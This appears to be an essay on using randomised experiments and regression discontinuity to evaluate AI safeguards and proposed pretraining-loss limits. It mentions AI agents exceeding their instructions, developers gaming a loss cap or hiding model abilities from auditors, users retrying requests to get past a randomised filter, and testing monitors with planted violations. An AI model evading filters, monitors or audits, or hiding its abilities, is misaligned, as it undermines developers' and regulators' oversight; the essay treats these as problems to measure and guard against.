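Michael Abramowicz, Ian Ayres and Yair Listokin (2011) argue in *Randomizing Law* that legislatures and agencies should assign rules at random much more often. People disagree about regulation partly because the evidence is poor, and a randomised rule can produce evidence that both sides accept. A legislature could even specify in the law which result would make the rule permanent.

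A lottery treats like cases differently, which invites a legal objection. US courts usually require only a rational basis for differences in economic regulation, and wanting to find out what works can be a rational basis. In 1973 a federal appeals court allowed New York to try out work programmes for welfare recipients in only some districts. In the EU, exempting a randomly chosen half of the models near a threshold would need new legislation, because the AI Act doesn't provide for it. The AI Office could probably copy California more easily, by drawing lots to decide which providers it examines first.

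### Randomising inside one developer

A developer has few models but a huge number of users, and it can switch many safeguards on or off for individual users. Suppose one account in 1,000 gets seriously harmful help in a month, and a new filter would cut that rate by a fifth. The developer would need about 350,000 accounts with the filter and as many without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and a popular chatbot has many times that number.

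The developer has to choose the unit of randomisation carefully. If it randomises requests, someone whose request the filter blocks can ask again. When half of all requests go unfiltered, two tries give a 75 per cent chance of getting past the filter and five tries give 97 per cent. The data would show the filter blocking what it should, even though determined users could usually get past it by retrying. Randomising accounts is better, but people can open several, so accounts that share a payment method or an employer should go into the same group. The developer should also have a separate system judge the harm in both groups, because the filter's own log covers only accounts that have it.

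Internal teams are a natural unit for safeguards on AI agents, such as stricter permissions or closer monitoring. The outcome could be how often agents do things nobody authorised. The sample is much smaller here because one team's agents share tasks and settings. With 40 teams, the company could reliably detect only an effect of at least about 0.9 between-team standard deviations, even if it logged millions of actions.

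These experiments suit harm that is frequent and tied to particular users or tasks, including fraud, attempts to bypass safeguards, and agents exceeding their instructions. They can also measure a safeguard's side effects, such as how many harmless requests a filter refuses. They can't measure how well a company protects a model's weights from theft, because everyone in the company uses the same weights and network. A decision not to train or release a model has no control group of accounts either, and a company can't learn from its own users how its rivals respond.

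The effect on rare catastrophes is harder to measure, because results from common misuse may not apply to them. Suppose amateurs make 1,000 attempts to get help with a weapon and experts make 10, and a filter stops 90 per cent of the amateur attempts and 20 per cent of the expert ones. The experiment would show that the filter stops 89 per cent of all attempts, even though eight of the ten expert attempts succeed. To measure the effect on experts, a developer would need to pay skilled testers to attack both versions, and it would have far fewer testers than users.

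### Three objections to experimenting

The most serious objection is to withholding a safeguard in order to learn about it. Comparisons with medicine don't fully answer this objection, because patients in a drug trial consent to the risk, while most victims of AI misuse are bystanders who have not consented.

The expected harm may still be small compared with the harm that the results could prevent. Suppose a safeguard prevents six incidents a year per million users. Leaving it off 500,000 accounts for three months would allow 0.75 extra incidents on average. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the results lead the developer to keep the safeguard for 100 million users when it would otherwise have dropped it, the trial prevents 60 incidents a year on average. If no result would change the developer's decision, the trial shouldn't go ahead, because it would allow extra incidents without preventing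 any.

It is better to randomize only the safeguards above the required minimum, so that everyone keeps the standard protection and a lottery decides who gets something extra. For a compute threshold, the rule would still cover every model above 10²⁵ FLOP, and a lottery would extend the safeguard to half of the models between 3.2 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵. With 15 models in that band, the standard error would be about 0.52, the same as for an ordinary regression discontinuity design with all 60 models. Anthropic, which already calls its 14-day wait an experiment, could similarly draw each wait at random between 14 and 28 days.

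This doesn't show whether the required minimum itself works, but not knowing seems acceptable for the most dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons. An independent board should also approve any trial and be able to stop it early.

A developer might also object that publishing scores helps its rivals. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, acknowledges that OpenAI's pretraining figures show competitors more clearly where the company stands, but considers shared safety measures more urgent. Anthropic, by contrast, redacted parts of METR's assessment. Researchers don't need every score to be made public immediately, though. A regulator could hold the figures and run the registered analysis itself, or a company could publish them a year later.

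Publishing a test can also help developers train for it. Keeping the tasks secret and drawing new ones each time, as in the invented commitment above, mostly prevents this, as long as the developer doesn't have the tasks.

The remaining objection is that a careful developer should often act before a model crosses the threshold. Waiting just to give a researcher a clean comparison would be absurd. Anthropic acted early when it delayed its next training run to meet what Amodei, in the passage StanislavKrym quotes, called "a higher standard of alignment and security".

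A developer can act before a score reaches the limit and still leave evidence that researchers can use. If it routinely acts when a score comes within five points of the limit, it can write that margin into the rule, which makes the real cutoff five points lower. If it acts on judgement, it can record the score, the date and the reason. For the delay, Anthropic could publish the standard it wanted to reach and how far short of it the company was in November. One such record can't identify an effect, but twenty from several developers might show whether improvement usually follows early action.

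### A limit on pretraining loss

In November 2026 Pachocki proposed a threshold based partly on pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. Nobody has adopted the threshold yet, so developers still have time to write it well. Pretraining loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that a model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

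*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of the proposal, in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70. Developers would commit to keeping loss above some limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the current monitoring of models' written reasoning.

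Progress towards that range is fast. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the losses OpenAI published for 13 models, all measured on the same sample of the company's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. At the old pace, a developer would take 11 months to get from 0.70 to 0.68. At the new pace it would take less than seven weeks, so few models would ever be close to the cutoff.

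Loss has some advantages as a running variable because developers measure it for every base model, released or not, and no committee has to interpret it. But Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises doubts about OpenAI's figures. The text sample is small, the company changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the measurement itself may have produced the shape of the curve.

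Comparing companies is harder still, because Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two companies' models predict the same 1,000 characters equally well. One splits the text into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.70, and the other into 350 tokens with an average loss of 0.50. The total loss is 175 for both, or 0.175 per character, but under a limit on loss per token, the second would count as far more advanced. Davidmanheim notes that OpenAI staff said this is easy to adjust for. The rule still has to include the adjustment before anyone measures a model.

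Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December with the company's own loss curve and three criticisms of loss as a limit. One is that loss doesn't capture reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks and get feedback. The scores below, on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, come from 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), and the approximate losses come from Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026).

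| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. This is a strong argument against relying on loss alone to contain danger. It matters less for measuring effects, because a regression discontinuity design needs capability to change smoothly at the cutoff. Differences in capability between models with the same loss make the estimate noisier but don't bias it.

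Models at the cutoff would also become more capable over time. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed loss, their capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models. If the same held for the leading developers, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

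Kaplan's next criticism is that developers could make their loss look worse while barely harming the model, which would invalidate an RD study. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss on ordinary text is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. They suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly train the model further to bring out any ability the company has hidden. Even an honest developer could watch the loss fall during training and choose to stop at 0.701, and models would then cluster on the permitted side of the limit.

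Kaplan also expects a cap on pretraining to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which in his view carries a greater risk of unintended model behaviour. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. A study of the cap should therefore count such incidents and record how much reinforcement learning each company does, because measuring only loss could make the cap look successful even if the risk had risen.

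The measured effect also depends on the date of measurement. Larsen and colleagues, who support the proposal despite its flaws, warn that companies would keep discovering better algorithms while the limit was in force and could use them all once it was lifted. If a limit kept capabilities 5 points below trend for six months and companies caught up within another six, a researcher would find a 5-point effect when the limit ended and none six months later. The researcher should fix both measurement dates in advance.

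Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Faisal says outside auditors working inside each company would check the figures. The capability score looks like the best of these triggers for a study, because it reflects later training and developers can't set it as precisely as loss. Loss would still be worth publishing, measured per character on shared text, so that researchers can adjust for it.

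If every leading developer stops at the same limit, none is left for comparison, whatever metric the limit uses. A lottery among models would take far too long, since OpenAI has published losses for only 13 models in about four years. The milestone for lifting the limit is much easier to study, because it concerns monitoring, which a company can test every day. Suppose the developers agreed that a new monitor must catch at least 80 per cent of the rule violations that testers secretly plant among the work of AI agents. If it caught 340 of 400, the rate would be 85 per cent with a standard error of 1.8 points, enough to conclude that the monitor had passed. To find out whether agents also break fewer rules under the new monitor, the company could assign it to a randomly chosen half of its teams.
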